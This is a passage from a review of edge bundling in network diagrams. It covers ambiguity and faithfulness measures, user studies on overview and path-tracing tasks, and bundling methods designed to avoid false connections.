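where |E| is the number of edges, d(u, v) is the length of the drawn curve between nodes u and v, and ‖u − v‖ is the straight-line distance between them. A value of 1 means that every edge is straight. Distortion says little about whether a reader can identify an edge. Take two parallel edges that are 10 units long and 1 unit apart, and merge them for the middle 6 units. Each gets only about 1% longer, but a reader can no longer tell which ends belong together.

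**Ambiguity** addresses that problem directly:

ambiguity = Σ |false neighbours| / Σ |all implied neighbours|.

Both sums run over each end of every edge. To find the implied neighbours, a program divides the drawing into small squares and looks for edges that come close together at an angle below 7.5 degrees, because earlier experiments had linked such small angles to poor readability. It assumes that a reader could switch from one such edge to the other. In the trunk that holds A–C and B–D, a reader starting at A could arrive at C or D, so A has two implied neighbours, one of which (D) is false. Each of the other three nodes also has two implied neighbours, one of them false, so the score is 4/8, or 0.5.

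The score depends on the real network as well as the picture. The seven networks behind a two-by-two trunk produce the same drawing, but they get different scores:

| Edges in the real network | Networks of this kind | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

When all four edges are present, every connection the drawing suggests is real, so the score is perfect. But a reader who has only the drawing still can't tell which of the seven possible networks it shows. A low score therefore means that readers who believe what they see will seldom be wrong, but they may still be unable to work out the network from the drawing.

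*Edge-Path Bundling* applied the three measures to a random graph of 1,000 nodes joined in pairs by 500 edges. No two edges share a node, so the graph has no larger structure.

| Drawing | Ink | Distortion | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Force-directed bundling | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| KDEEB | 0.43 | 1.19 | 0.99 |

In the drawing made by KDEEB, the density-based method, 99% of the implied connections are false, even though it covers less than half as many pixels as the straight-line drawing and makes the average edge only 19% longer. In the straight-line drawing, 50% of the implied connections are already false because many of its lines cross at shallow angles, so a bundled drawing's percentage should be compared with 50% rather than with zero.

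The measure also has a setting, δ, for how strictly to define a false neighbour. At δ = 1, only nodes joined by a direct edge count as connected, while at δ = 3 a path of up to three edges is enough. On the US airline graph, straight lines score 0.59 at δ = 1, but they and all the bundled drawings fall to zero at δ = 3. The higher setting suits someone asking whether a passenger can get from one city to another with at most two changes, but only δ = 1 is relevant to whether there is a direct flight.

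For bundles, AmbiguityVis instead scores each pair of edges by how far apart they are, how much their lengths differ and how far they are from parallel. Wang and colleagues treat close, parallel edges of equal length as the least ambiguous to bundle. This is a reasonable test of whether a bundle is tidy, but A–C and B–D would pass it easily, even though they are the standard example of two edges that a bundle makes impossible to tell apart.

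### Faithfulness and lost information

Nguyen and Eades, who developed the idea of faithfulness with Seok-Hee Hong, divide it into three kinds. Information faithfulness is the strictest, and they measure it as

1 / (number of networks that give the same drawing).

A two-by-two trunk scores 1/7 whichever of the seven possible networks it represents, which fixes the weakness in the ambiguity score. But a three-by-three trunk scores 1/265, and almost any real bundle would score close to zero, so the score is little use for comparing methods.

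A drawing is task-faithful if it gives the right answer to a particular question, so the same bundled drawing can be faithful for one task and unfaithful for another. The two-by-two trunk, for example, is faithful for the overview task of telling whether the two sides are connected, but not for the tracing task of telling whether A is connected to D.

Change faithfulness requires that a change in the data produce a matching change in the picture. Nguyen and Eades measure it as e^(−r), where r is the size of the change in the picture divided by the size of the change in the data. This formula is flawed because if the picture does not change at all, r is 0 and the score is 1, the best possible. Their own pair of networks, which differ in almost 10% of their edges but look identical once bundled, would score 1.

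Wu and colleagues measure lost information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If their program finds N routes between two nodes, they assume N + 1 equally likely cases, one for each route the real edge could follow and one for no edge, so the uncertainty is log₂(N + 1) bits. Two routes give 1.58 bits and three give 2. They sum this over all pairs of nodes. In their six-node example, the straight-line drawing has 3 bits of uncertainty and the bundled one has 8. They also check coverage, the share of real edges for which the drawing has at least one visible route.

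The ranking in that example is sensible, but the numbers are hard to take literally. A single clear line between two nodes has N = 1 but counts as one bit of uncertainty, so the plain drawing of three edges scores 3 instead of 0. The method also treats each pair of nodes separately, so it gives the two-by-two trunk 4 bits, one for each possible edge, although choosing among the seven possible networks takes only 2.81 bits.

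### What the measures leave out

None of these numbers is an error rate, so an ambiguity score of 0.5 does not mean that readers get half their answers wrong. A reader who knows how bundling works may recognize a merged trunk and say that they can't tell which nodes it connects. For a drawing with the same score, a reader who has never seen bundling may confidently name the wrong node and act on a connection that doesn't exist.

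The measures also rely on untested assumptions about what people see. The ambiguity program treats a crossing at 7 degrees as confusing and one at 8 degrees as clear, and it gives every false neighbour the same weight, however unlikely the route. It checks only one switch between edges at a time, so it can miss a false route made from parts of three edges. Bae and Cave note that measures of network drawings often focus on small details, such as whether two edges cross, and that researchers know little about how people perceive larger patterns, even in common network drawings.

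Wallinger and Kobourov found the same gap in bundling research. Most papers report their measures without naming the tasks those measures are supposed to predict. Of the 49 papers that mentioned tasks, only eight considered whether a bundle a reader sees is genuine or a product of the method. They say that only experiments with readers can show whether people can tell real bundles from false ones, and which measures predict how well they do.

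## Does bundling help people see the overall structure?

Most researchers who write about bundling say it helps people see the overall structure. Of the 49 papers in which Wallinger and Kobourov found tasks, 31 claim that a method shows major flows, makes clusters visible or brings out groups of connections. Thirty-two papers describe bundling as a way to get an overview or to reveal structure by reducing clutter.

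Such claims show which uses researchers have in mind, but not how well people read bundled diagrams. Wallinger and Kobourov sorted the 444 mentions by the kind of question and its subject. This table leaves out 46 mentions that involve several diagrams.

| Kind of question | Single edge | Bundle | Whole diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| Which one is it, or where? | 52 | 80 | 51 |
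| What is it made up of? | 0 | 36 | 5 |
| How much is there? | 1 | 26 | 7 |
| How do two of them differ? | 0 | 20 | – |
| Does it reflect the data? | 17 | 9 | 72 |

Wallinger and Kobourov counted following an edge under "Which one is it, or where?", along with reading a value such as an edge's weight, so it is not part of the two zeros. Single edges have 52 mentions in that category, some of which may be warnings that bundling makes the task harder.

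For the counts, a language model went through the papers first, and a person then checked every entry and corrected about 15%. Wallinger and Kobourov agreed on their categories together instead of coding the papers separately, so they have no measure of how often two people would disagree. A recount would surely still show the contrast between 80 and 0, but it might not show the smaller differences.

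Few researchers have tested the claims on readers. Three experiments with readers tested different uses of bundling: exploring large programs, comparing groups of citations, and finding people with shared connections.

### Exploring a large program

Holten's 2006 paper left open how hierarchical bundling compares with ordinary network diagrams on large graphs. In 2009, Telea, Hoogendorp and colleagues made that comparison in *Extraction and Visualization of Call Dependencies for Large C/C++ Code Bases*. They asked five experienced developers to study unfamiliar programs. In the diagrams, the nodes were functions, grouped by file and folder, and the edges were calls between them.

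The developers used Tulip, a general graph-drawing program with a choice of layouts, for the unbundled diagrams. They used SolidSX, which the researchers had built, for the bundled ones. SolidSX places functions around a circle, shows files and folders as rings outside them, and bundles the calls across the middle. The developers practised with both programs for a few days on small examples.

Most of the questions were overview tasks. The developers had to identify the main components, describe how these communicated and judge whether the program was modular, meaning its parts depended little on each other. They also looked for functions that nothing called. Other questions were more specific, such as where the program used a given set of functions. A sixth person, who knew the programs well, did the tasks separately and checked the others' answers.

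Bundling helped more when the graph was larger. For a Firefox plugin with 677 nodes and 936 edges, the bundled and unbundled diagrams worked about equally well. Bison, a parser generator, has 868 functions (nodes) and 5,535 calls (edges). The developers could tell from its unbundled diagram that its three main parts were tightly connected, but little else about the calls. The bundled diagram showed the links between each pair of parts separately.

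The largest program, a code-analysis tool called Oink, has 23,497 functions and 242,132 calls. Every Tulip layout of it produced a solid tangle or failed to finish. The bundled diagram remained usable, although the researchers had to let users collapse files and folders because the full set of calls was sometimes too much. The diagram showed few calls between Oink's core and two of its components, and many within the core. This matched the account of a programmer who had worked on Oink for more than two years.

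All five developers strongly preferred the bundled diagrams for graphs of more than a few hundred nodes. Telea and colleagues noticed that the developers also finished tasks three to five times faster with the bundled diagrams, typically in one to three minutes. But the researchers did not time the tasks rigorously or report error rates.

The speed-up may have had as much to do with the software as with the bundling. Producing a typical view took about a minute and a half in SolidSX and about five minutes in Tulip, more than three times as long. Telea and colleagues attributed the speed-up to the diagrams because the two programs had similar search and selection tools, but SolidSX's simpler interface, designed for this kind of data, could also have helped.

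The diagrams also differed in ways other than how they drew edges. Of the six reasons the developers gave for preferring SolidSX, only one, less cluttered edges, was clearly about bundling. The others included readable labels, quick responses and a layout that changed little when they hid some nodes. Uncalled functions were easy to find because they sat on the ring with no line attached, but straight lines on the same ring would have shown that too.

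Telea and colleagues acknowledged trying only some of the possible unbundled layouts. Ersoy (2013), one of the researchers, calls the study informal in the doctoral thesis *Image-Based Graph Visualization* and adds that overlapping bundles were hard to follow. The study is reasonable evidence that developers preferred one complete tool to another for large programs. To measure what bundling contributed, researchers would need to keep the nodes in place and change only the edges.

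### Changing only the bundling strength

*The Influence of Edge Bundling on Visual Information Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which students viewed a network of citations between papers on information visualization. The papers were arranged on a ring divided into 16 intervals, which were labelled with letters so that students could not use what they knew about publication years. Li's 2022 thesis at the University of Technology Sydney, *Enhance the Perception in Viewing Business Data*, reprints the experiment.

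The researchers drew the network at bundling strengths of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. They used layered edge bundling, which separates edges by direction so that bundles heading different ways interfere less. Each of 200 students saw one of the four pictures and could not zoom in or change the strength. All four pictures used the same colouring method, with contrasting colours for neighbouring bundles.

Most of the questions were about which intervals, or groups of intervals, had the most connections between them. Another was about which area of the picture had the most lines crossing it. These were all overview tasks, because none required a student to follow a particular citation from one paper to another, though Li calls some of them "topology-based". The researchers added a question to check that students were paying attention and understood what thick lines meant. They excluded the 17 who got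 it wrong, leaving 183.

The next table compares accuracy at each bundling strength with accuracy on the straight-line picture. Each number is a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Question | What students compared | Strength 0.3 | Strength 0.7 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
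| 1 | Single intervals | 0.005 | < 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 2 | Single intervals | 0.003 | 0.921 | 0.035 |
| 3 | Single intervals | 0.267 | < 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 5 | One interval and several neighbouring ones | 0.672 | 0.070 | 0.307 |
| 7 | Groups of three intervals | 0.291 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 8 | Groups of four intervals | 0.915 | < 0.001 | 0.437 |
| 9 | Areas crossed by lines | 0.197 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

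A medium bundling strength of 0.7 gave the best accuracy overall. Students who saw that diagram did significantly better than the straight-line group on five of these seven questions, though no better on question 2. They also did better on most questions than students who saw weaker or stronger bundling.

Li reports that full-strength bundling improved accuracy on five questions, but on one of them, question 7, it probably made students less accurate than straight lines did at comparing groups of three intervals. On that question, the medium and full-strength groups each differed significantly from the straight-line group, and they differed even more from each other (p < 0.001). Because the groups were nearly equal in size, this makes sense only if one did better than the straight-line group and the other did worse. Li identifies medium strength as the best overall, so the full-strength group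 probably did worse.

The medium and full-strength bundling groups were also both significantly faster than the straight-line group, but weak bundling made no significant difference. Students took about four to six minutes on average to answer all the questions.

The benefit depended on whether people could see where the bundles ended. Before the experiment, seven graduate students specializing in information visualization tried 13 true-or-false questions. On three of the questions, only half of their answers were correct, no better than guessing. Those questions involved two intervals, c and o, where edges overlapped and their ends were hard to see. In interval o, the ends were scattered and some bundles had similar colours.

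The researchers dropped the three questions on which even specialists had been guessing, but they kept questions 4 and 6, which involved the same two intervals. Unclear ends therefore affected five of the original 13 questions. Bundling strength made no significant difference to accuracy on questions 4 and 6. Because the experiment left out the other three, its results describe bundling in fairly favourable conditions.

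After each question, students rated its difficulty on a seven-point scale. Those who saw medium bundling rated question 4 significantly easier than those who saw straight lines, but they were no more accurate. Bundling can apparently make a question feel easier without helping people answer it. Someone who chooses between diagrams by asking readers which they prefer, as Telea and colleagues largely did, could mistake that feeling for better understanding.

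### Finding groups with shared connections

In 2018, Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested a different kind of bundle in *The Effect of Edge Bundling and Seriation on Sensemaking of Biclusters*. A bicluster is two sets of nodes in which every node in one set is connected to every node in the other. For example, four students who all take the same three courses form a bicluster with 12 edges. The researchers' diagrams list people in one column and courses, companies or other items in another. An algorithm finds the biclusters, and the program draws each one as a bundle between the columns. In the example, the bundle replaces the 12 edges with seven strands, one for each student and one for each course.

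These bundles avoid much of the ambiguity described earlier. A fully merged trunk between three nodes on each side can represent 265 different networks. If the trunk represents a bicluster, all nine edges must be present, so only one network fits. A reader who knows that the trunk represents a bicluster can therefore work out every connection.

Twenty graduate students each used four diagrams, two with bundles and two without. One diagram of each kind had its columns in random order, and the other had them sorted to place items with similar connections close together. Each diagram had 58 nodes, 83 connections and 14 biclusters. The students had up to 20 minutes per diagram to find groups of people with something in common, such as similar work experience, travel preferences or shopping habits.

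The researchers prepared six answers for each diagram. Two were biclusters as the algorithm had found them. For the other four, participants had to merge two biclusters, often based on what the labels meant. For instance, two groups of people might have worked at different companies, but all in information technology. An answer counted as justified if it at least partly matched a prepared one and the participant could give evidence for it.

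Bundling significantly increased the share of answers that were justified, whether or not the columns were sorted. Participants also looked at fewer nodes per justified answer with bundles. Sorting the columns reduced the number of nodes they looked at but did not improve their answers.

Sorting also misled some people. When the sorted diagram had no bundles, half of the participants gave the same unjustified answer, combining two groups that happened to be next to each other at the bottom of the columns. Only two of the 20 made that mistake when the sorted diagram had bundles. Sun and colleagues think the bundles made people consider what the labels meant instead of relying on position.

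In the main experiment, participants were no faster with bundles than without them. In an earlier pilot, four volunteers had taken almost twice as long without bundles, but most of the answers were biclusters that bundles show directly. The researchers then made the main experiment's tasks depend more on merging biclusters. Bundles may therefore save time when the answer is already a bundle, and much less when the reader has to decide whether two groups belong together, though a pilot with four people is too small to be sure.

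The bundles also changed how people described what they saw. Without bundles, nine participants justified answers by saying that a group had strong or the strongest connections. With bundles, none of the nine did, and seven of them gave exact numbers instead, for example that three people had each visited two of three parks. Sun and colleagues conclude that bundles suit questions about which people share which connections, while separate edges suit questions about how strongly two groups are linked overall. The claim about separate edges is a guess based on what participants said, because none of the tasks tested it.

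The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. Pointing at a node highlighted related nodes in every diagram, but the highlighting followed bundles in one version and individual edges in the other. The diagrams also covered different subjects, and each dataset appeared in only one version, so participants may have known more about the labels in some versions than in others.

More fundamentally, only the bundled version gave participants the results of an algorithm that had searched for groups. The experiment shows that people can make good use of those results when bundles display them, but not whether a list of the same groups beside an unbundled diagram would have worked as well.

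### Where bundling is likely to help

Bundling seems most useful for an overview when bundles match groups the reader cares about. The bundles followed files and folders in the program diagrams, ran between publication years in the citation ring, and represented people with the same connections in the two-column diagrams. *An empirical study on the impact of edge bundling on user comprehension* (McGee and Dingliana, 2012) also found that bundling helped people recognize links between clusters more quickly.

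It is less clear whether the same benefits extend to force-directed or density-based bundling, where a bundle may reflect little more than the layout. Li expects similar results with other methods but says nobody has established this. Layered edge bundling may be an easier case than most, because *Visualizing Large Graphs by Layering and Bundling Graph Edges*, which introduced it, lists distinguishable and traceable bundles among its aims.

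None of the three experiments included a network without real groups. Someone asked to find the main connections in Hurter and colleagues' bundled drawing of a random graph would probably pick the thickest bundle, as a student might on the citation ring. That would often be the right answer on the citation ring, so good performance there doesn't show that people can recognize a meaningless bundle.

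The amount of clutter probably matters too. Bundling gave the developers no clear advantage on the plugin with 936 edges but a large one on much bigger programs. Sun and colleagues found a benefit with only 83 edges, but their bundles also contained the algorithm's results. Li and colleagues tested only one network, so they could not measure how the best bundling strength changes with the number of edges.

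Another way to give an overview, besides bundling edges or drawing them as straight lines, is to merge nodes. A developer who wants to know which two packages depend on each other most could merge each package into one node and label the line between each pair with the exact number of calls. None of the experiments compared bundling with this kind of diagram.

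## Does bundling make single connections harder to follow?

Bundling probably does make single connections harder to follow, but researchers assumed so long before they had much evidence. In 2012, Xu, Rooney and colleagues left bundled drawings out of the experiments in *A User Study on Curved Edges in Graph Visualization* because they considered such drawings unsuitable for questions about particular connections, citing Holten's 2006 paper. Fourteen years later, Wallinger and Kobourov wrote that experiments on how well people perform tasks with bundled drawings were still rare.

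### Bundled lines against straight ones

McGee and Dingliana made the most direct comparison, also in 2012. According to later accounts of their experiment, people traced paths more slowly and less accurately in bundled diagrams than in unbundled ones, but recognized links between clusters more quickly. Unfamiliarity or poor drawing alone probably doesn't explain the slower, less accurate tracing, because either would likely have made people worse at both tasks.

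Only this one study supports the finding about tracing. Telea and colleagues also compared bundled with unbundled diagrams but did not measure tracing, and a later experiment measured tracing but did not include straight lines. We also know the direction of the effect but not its size, which matters when deciding whether to bundle. A developer might accept an extra second per question in return for a clearer overview, but not an extra wrong answer in every five.

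How much bundling hinders tracing must depend on how well people can trace the same network with straight lines. In the densest networks that Yoghourdjian and colleagues tested, people were already guessing with straight lines, so bundling can hardly make tracing worse. A network of ten nodes and a dozen edges has little clutter to remove, so any ambiguity that bundling adds comes with little benefit. Bundling probably does the most harm in networks that people can still trace when the lines are straight.

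### Finding short paths in four kinds of drawing

In 2017, Bach, Henry Riche and colleagues, in *Towards Unambiguous Edge Bundling*, timed 15 people as they looked for paths in small directed networks. They believed that nobody had tested bundling on users before, which overlooks both McGee and Dingliana's experiment and the 2009 study of developers. None of their participants had expertise in graph theory, and each of them used four kinds of drawing:

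- Ordinary bundling, for which the researchers chose KDEEB, the density-based method described earlier.
- Metro-style bundling, which runs edges side by side with small gaps between them, like the lines on a metro map, and steers them around nodes they do not join.
- Confluent drawings, which merge edges only where every smooth route through the merged part is a real connection.
- Power graphs, which put a box around nodes with the same neighbours and replace their separate edges with one edge to the box.

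The networks had 7, 10 or 15 nodes and about 20, 30 or 50 edges. Each drawing marked a start node and an end node, and participants had to find the length of the shortest path between them. The path had one to four edges, or did not exist. Pressing the space bar stopped the clock and hid the diagram, so participants could not check it while choosing their answer from a list. With each technique, participants did 12 practice trials and then 18 that counted, for a total of 270 counted trials per technique across all participants.

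| Technique | Correct answers | Average time when correct |
|---|---|---|
| Power graph | 86% | 9.3 seconds |
| Metro-style bundling | about 84% | 13.5 seconds |
| Confluent drawing | 77% | 12.8 seconds |
| Ordinary bundling | 77% | 17.2 seconds |

The 84% figure follows from the overall error rate of 19% and could be off by a few points. Power graphs were significantly more accurate than confluent drawings and ordinary bundling, and significantly faster than all three alternatives. Ordinary bundling was significantly slower than everything else. People took 27% longer to reach a correct answer with ordinary bundling than with metro-style bundling, which also groups edges but keeps each line visible.

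People therefore took longer with ordinary bundling than with confluent drawings, but were no less accurate. Bach and colleagues suspect that participants spent the extra seconds working out which line went where. That seems likely, since ambiguous spots remained in the densest parts of the drawings, but response times alone can't show what people were doing. If the extra time did keep them accurate, readers in more of a hurry would make more mistakes.

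The researchers also bundled the edges more loosely than usual, so that individual lines were visible and the task was achievable at all. *Edge-Path Bundling* lists KDEEB among the three methods with the highest ambiguity scores on its generated test graphs, so accuracy would probably have fallen below 77% at full bundling strength. How fast it would fall is unknown. Li and colleagues varied bundling strength but asked only overview questions.

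A more serious gap is that the experiment had no unbundled drawings, which the researchers left out to keep the sessions short. An earlier experiment by Tim Dwyer and others found that people identify shortest paths faster in power graphs than in regular node-link diagrams. Power graphs therefore did better than both straight lines and ordinary bundling, but these results don't show which of those two is better.

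The comparison with power graphs was not entirely even, either. The networks came from Dwyer's experiment, whose designers had generated them with groups of similarly connected nodes, the structure that power graphs exploit. Node positions also differed, because ordinary bundling used a standard force-directed layout while the programs for power graphs and confluent drawings calculated their own. Some of the difference between 9.3 and 17.2 seconds may therefore come from where the nodes were rather than how the edges were drawn.

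### A direct link that six people missed

The clearest mistake in the experiment happened with a confluent drawing, not with ordinary bundling. In one network, an edge connected the start node directly to the end node, so the correct path length was one edge. Six of the 15 participants answered two because they overlooked that edge and reported a route through another node.

The six people who missed the direct edge overlooked information that was in the drawing, whereas a merged trunk leaves the connections ambiguous. Every smooth route in a confluent drawing is a real connection, so Nguyen and Eades' perfect reader would have found the edge.

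Bach and colleagues reviewed all the errors people made with confluent drawings and offered two explanations. The first is that where several curves meet, some stand out more than others, and the eye tends to follow the prominent one. In this drawing, the two-step route may have looked like the main line and the direct edge like a minor branch. The second is that they had told participants to answer as fast as they could, so people might have stopped at the first path they found without looking for a shorter one.

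Asking participants directly whether an edge joins the two nodes could help separate the two explanations. If people merely stopped early, they would do much better on that question, but if the prominent curve drew their eyes away, they might still say no. The experiment did not include it, but participants were generally confident in their answers, which Bach and colleagues took as a sign that confluent drawings can mislead. They suggest that loosening the bundles might help, as they had done for ordinary bundling but not for confluent drawings. This difference may have put the confluent drawings at a disadvantage.

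In the software example, the same mistake would lead a developer to think that the billing module reaches the logging module only through the dates module, so he might leave billing's direct call to logging broken. This is the reverse of path endpoint ambiguity, which makes an indirect link look direct.

Mistakes about path length seem to have been common. When Bach and colleagues scored answers only on whether they were right about a path existing, the error rate for confluent drawings fell from 23% to 8%. So in about two-thirds of the wrong answers, people had correctly seen that there was a path but got the number of steps wrong.

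In their abstract, Bach and colleagues write that confluent drawings are more likely than existing bundling techniques to let people perceive connections correctly. Their main accuracy result does not support this, because confluent drawings and ordinary bundling both scored 77%, which the researchers say in the body of the paper they had not expected. With only 15 participants, either technique could be several points more accurate than the other. The 8% error rate they report for confluent drawings might have supported the claim, but they give no matching figure for ordinary bundling. People did reach correct answers about four seconds sooner with confluent drawings, and generally preferred them.

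### Does bending the lines explain the cost?

Bundling bends an edge and moves it close to other edges or on top of them. If bending alone makes an edge hard to follow, then part of the difficulty does not come from ambiguity and would remain even if each line were drawn separately.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of bending edges without bundling them. In their first experiment, 28 people saw networks of 20, 50 and 100 nodes with two nodes highlighted, and had to say whether a path of exactly two edges joined them. The researchers drew each of the 30 networks three times, with straight, slightly curved or heavily curved edges, and kept the nodes in the same places. The table includes the length of each type of edge relative to a straight line, which follows from how the curves were constructed.

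| Edges | Extra length | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | none | 5.2 seconds | 84.5% |
| Slightly curved | about 7% | 6.4 seconds | 82.4% |
| Heavily curved | about 38% | 7.3 seconds | 67.5% |

All three differences in time were significant. The small drop in accuracy from straight to slightly curved edges was not significant, but the drop to heavily curved edges was. The question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Heavy curves therefore halved the advantage over guessing that people had with straight lines, even though no edges were merged.

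Bundled edges usually bend less than that. *Edge-Path Bundling* reports that force-directed bundling made edges only a few percent longer on average on generated graphs, a smaller increase than in the slight curves. KDEEB's average increase of 19% on the random graph falls between those of the slight and heavy curves. Judging by length alone, the bending in force-directed bundling should slow people down a little and cause few extra errors, and the bending in KDEEB should do somewhat more harm. This is a rough guide at best, because an average of a few percent can include some edges with long detours, and two curves of the same length can have very different shapes.

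Xu and colleagues chose at random which way each edge would curve, because they knew of no good method for choosing. A path could therefore swing one way and then sharply back at the next node. Bundling instead bends neighbouring edges the same way, which may make the curves easier to follow until they merge.

Bach and colleagues' results suggest that bending is not the whole explanation. Their confluent drawings also used smooth curves, at full strength, but participants took 12.8 seconds to answer correctly with them and 17.2 with the loosened ordinary bundles. If curvature were the main problem, the confluent drawings should not have been so much faster. The different node positions weaken this argument, but uncertainty about where each line leaves a bundle still seems the better explanation for most of the gap.

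Xu and colleagues' second experiment makes even the effect of slight curves less certain. They recruited 65 new people and added three tasks: finding the length of the shortest path, counting the edges at a node, and counting the neighbours two nodes share. The networks now had 50, 100 or 200 nodes. They replaced the heavy curves with a layout named after the artist Mark Lombardi, which bends edges only where this helps to space them evenly around a node.

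Across all four tasks, people with slightly curved edges took 12.8 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 for straight edges and 8.7 for Lombardi edges. Overall accuracy was about the same. But on the two-edge path question, the same task as in the first experiment, slight curves gave the best accuracy:

| Edges | Correct answers on the two-edge path question |
|---|---|
| Slightly curved | 90.5% |
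| Straight | 86.1% |
| Lombardi | 80.4% |

All three differences were significant. Still, it would be surprising if bending every edge slightly made paths easier to find. Each person in this experiment saw only one type of edge, so the 21 people with slight curves may have been slower and more careful, which would explain their better accuracy and some of their extra time. The first experiment is more reliable on this point because everyone saw all three types. The finding that heavy curves cause many more errors comes only from the first experiment, because the second did not test them.

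Xu and colleagues also counted how often edges crossed. In the first experiment, slight and heavy curves did not differ significantly in crossings, although people did much worse with the heavy ones. In the second experiment, straight lines had fewer crossings than Lombardi edges, but people did about equally well with both overall. Xu and colleagues concluded that for curved edges, the length of a path and the sharpness of its turns matter more than crossings.

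This is a problem for bundling, which removes crossings by routing edges along longer paths. But Xu and colleagues reached the conclusion by elimination and did not vary length or smoothness separately. Their networks were also sparse, with about 1.5 edges per node, so they had comparatively few crossings. In a network with thousands of crossings, removing them could well help readers more than the longer edges hinder them.

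An experiment could separate the effects of bending and merging edges by drawing one network three ways with the nodes fixed: with straight lines, with bundled edges, and with curves shaped like the bundled edges but spread far enough apart that none overlap. Comparing how well readers follow edges in the straight and spread-out versions would measure the effect of bending, and comparing the spread-out and bundled versions would measure the effect of merging.

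### Following connections that do not exist

Errors on a shortest-path task show that people misread a drawing, but not whether they noticed the mistake. In *How Do People Perceive Bundling?*, Wallinger, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) looked at this by having people describe what they saw in bundled and straight-line drawings of social networks. The participants had technical backgrounds but knew nothing about bundling algorithms. The tasks were open-ended, and the researchers analysed transcripts of what participants said and the marks they made on the drawings.

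Participants generally preferred the bundled drawings, but they tended to follow false connections in the tightly bundled ones. They also said these drawings were more ambiguous.

These participants noticed the ambiguity, at least in general terms, but followed the line anyway instead of stopping at the fork and saying that the answer was unclear. A caption warning that bundles can be ambiguous may therefore do little good, because readers can already see that. They lack a way to find out which particular connections are false.

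This finding comes from a single qualitative study, so there is no error rate. The tasks were open-ended, with no penalty for a wrong guess, and people might be more careful if a decision depended on one connection. Two of the researchers had helped develop edge-path bundling, which aims to prevent false connections, so an independent replication would be useful.

People more likely preferred the bundled drawings for their reduced clutter, which Wallinger and colleagues note, than simply for their curves. Xu and colleagues asked the 65 people in their second experiment, before any tasks, which type of edge looked best, and 50 chose straight lines. The networks in that experiment were sparse enough to look tidy with straight edges.

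In Bach and colleagues' experiment, too, participants' impressions did not reliably reflect how well they could follow an edge. Many felt less confident with power graphs than with confluent drawings, although they were significantly more accurate with power graphs. They also rated power graphs the hardest of the four techniques to learn.

Wallinger and colleagues also found that participants assigned more or fewer nodes to a cluster depending on where the bundles ran. Because the participants did not know the data, they used analogies to describe the shapes they saw, and the researchers warn that this could add meaning that the data does not have. A false connection can therefore mislead readers about a group as well as about two nodes. If a bundle passes close to a node on its way elsewhere, a reader may count that node as part of the group and then explain why it belongs there.

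## Can edges be bundled without creating false connections?

Yes, but the drawing then bundles fewer edges, takes up more space or requires moving the nodes. A program can avoid false connections by keeping every line visible, or by merging edges only when the network's structure justifies it.

### Keeping every line visible

Metro-style bundling, which Pupyrev and colleagues introduced in 2011, leaves a gap between neighbouring lines. In the four-node example, A–C and B–D would run side by side as separate lines, so a reader could follow each from end to end.

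Drawing bundled edges side by side takes more space than merging them. Twenty lines, each one pixel wide with two-pixel gaps, need a strip 58 pixels wide, while a fully merged trunk can be as thin as one line. Two hundred lines need 598 pixels, more than a third of a drawing 1,600 pixels across. Narrower gaps save space but make neighbouring lines harder to tell apart. Bach and colleagues note that following a line can take very careful inspection and that complex networks can still look cluttered. People did fairly well with metro-style bundling in their experiment, but those networks had about 50 edges at most, so the strips never became very wide.

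### Merging only edges that share a node

In *Ambiguity-Free Edge-Bundling for Interactive Graph Visualization*, Luo, Liu and colleagues allow two edges to merge only if they are close together and share a node. Edges A–C and B–D share no node, so they stay apart. Edges A–C and A–D can leave A as one line and fork later, and both branches are real edges from A.

The program starts by dividing the page into square cells, each with at most one node. It keeps splitting the cells that contain a node until they are no wider than

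U = √(area of the page / (4 × number of nodes)).

For 100 nodes on a page of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, U is 50 pixels. An edge that passes through another node's cell could appear to connect to that node, so the program bends it through an empty cell nearby. The program chooses the side of the node where the edge is likely to cross fewer of that node's edges.

The program then bundles edges that share a node. When several of them pass through the same empty cell, it pulls each one towards the centre of the cell by 2U / (U + L) of the distance, where L is the width of the cell. Edges move all the way to the centre in a cell of width U but only halfway in a cell of width 3U, which keeps the lines further apart where there is room.

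This rule prevents most of the merging that makes bundling useful for an overview. If 20 calls run between two packages and each involves a different pair of modules, the program bundles none of them. Luo and colleagues designed the method for close-up views and acknowledge that it cannot show the backbone of a network. In dense areas it also adds many small bends, which make edges harder to trace. If the program finds no suitable empty cell for a detour, it leaves the edge in place and highlights it in colour. It may also move a node halfway towards the centre of its cell. In the 100-node example, this could shift the node by up to 18 pixels, which would be a problem on a detailed map.

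The name "ambiguity-free" is a slight overstatement. If two edges from A and two from B pass through the same empty cell, the formula pulls both pairs towards the same centre, and Luo and colleagues give no rule for keeping the pairs apart. Their evidence for the method is a set of example pictures, mostly of a network of 1,589 scientists and 2,742 co-authorships. They did not test the method on readers or calculate ambiguity scores.

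### Merging only complete sets of connections

In power graphs and confluent drawings, edges that share no node can merge as long as every source in the bundle connects to every target. Suppose A, B and C each connect to X, Y and Z, for a total of nine edges. A power graph puts a box around A, B and C, another around X, Y and Z, and draws one edge between the boxes. In general, one edge between a box of m nodes and a box of n nodes replaces m × n separate edges. Finding the boxes that leave the fewest edges is computationally hard, so programs usually compute a good solution instead of the best one.

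Bach and colleagues build a confluent drawing from a power graph in four steps:

1. Replace each box with a junction, a point where lines can meet.
2. Connect each node to the junction for its box.
3. If one box is inside another, connect their two junctions.
4. Turn each edge that ended at a box into a line that ends at the box's junction.

The program then positions the nodes and junctions together and draws each edge as a smooth curve through the junctions on its route. If a junction has several lines entering and several leaving, the program splits it into two junctions with a short line between them. Without that line, the curves would seem to cross at a point instead of running together.

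The confluent drawing of the nine edges has three strands on the left, a trunk, and three strands on the right. These seven pieces replace nine lines, and every smooth route through them corresponds to a real edge.

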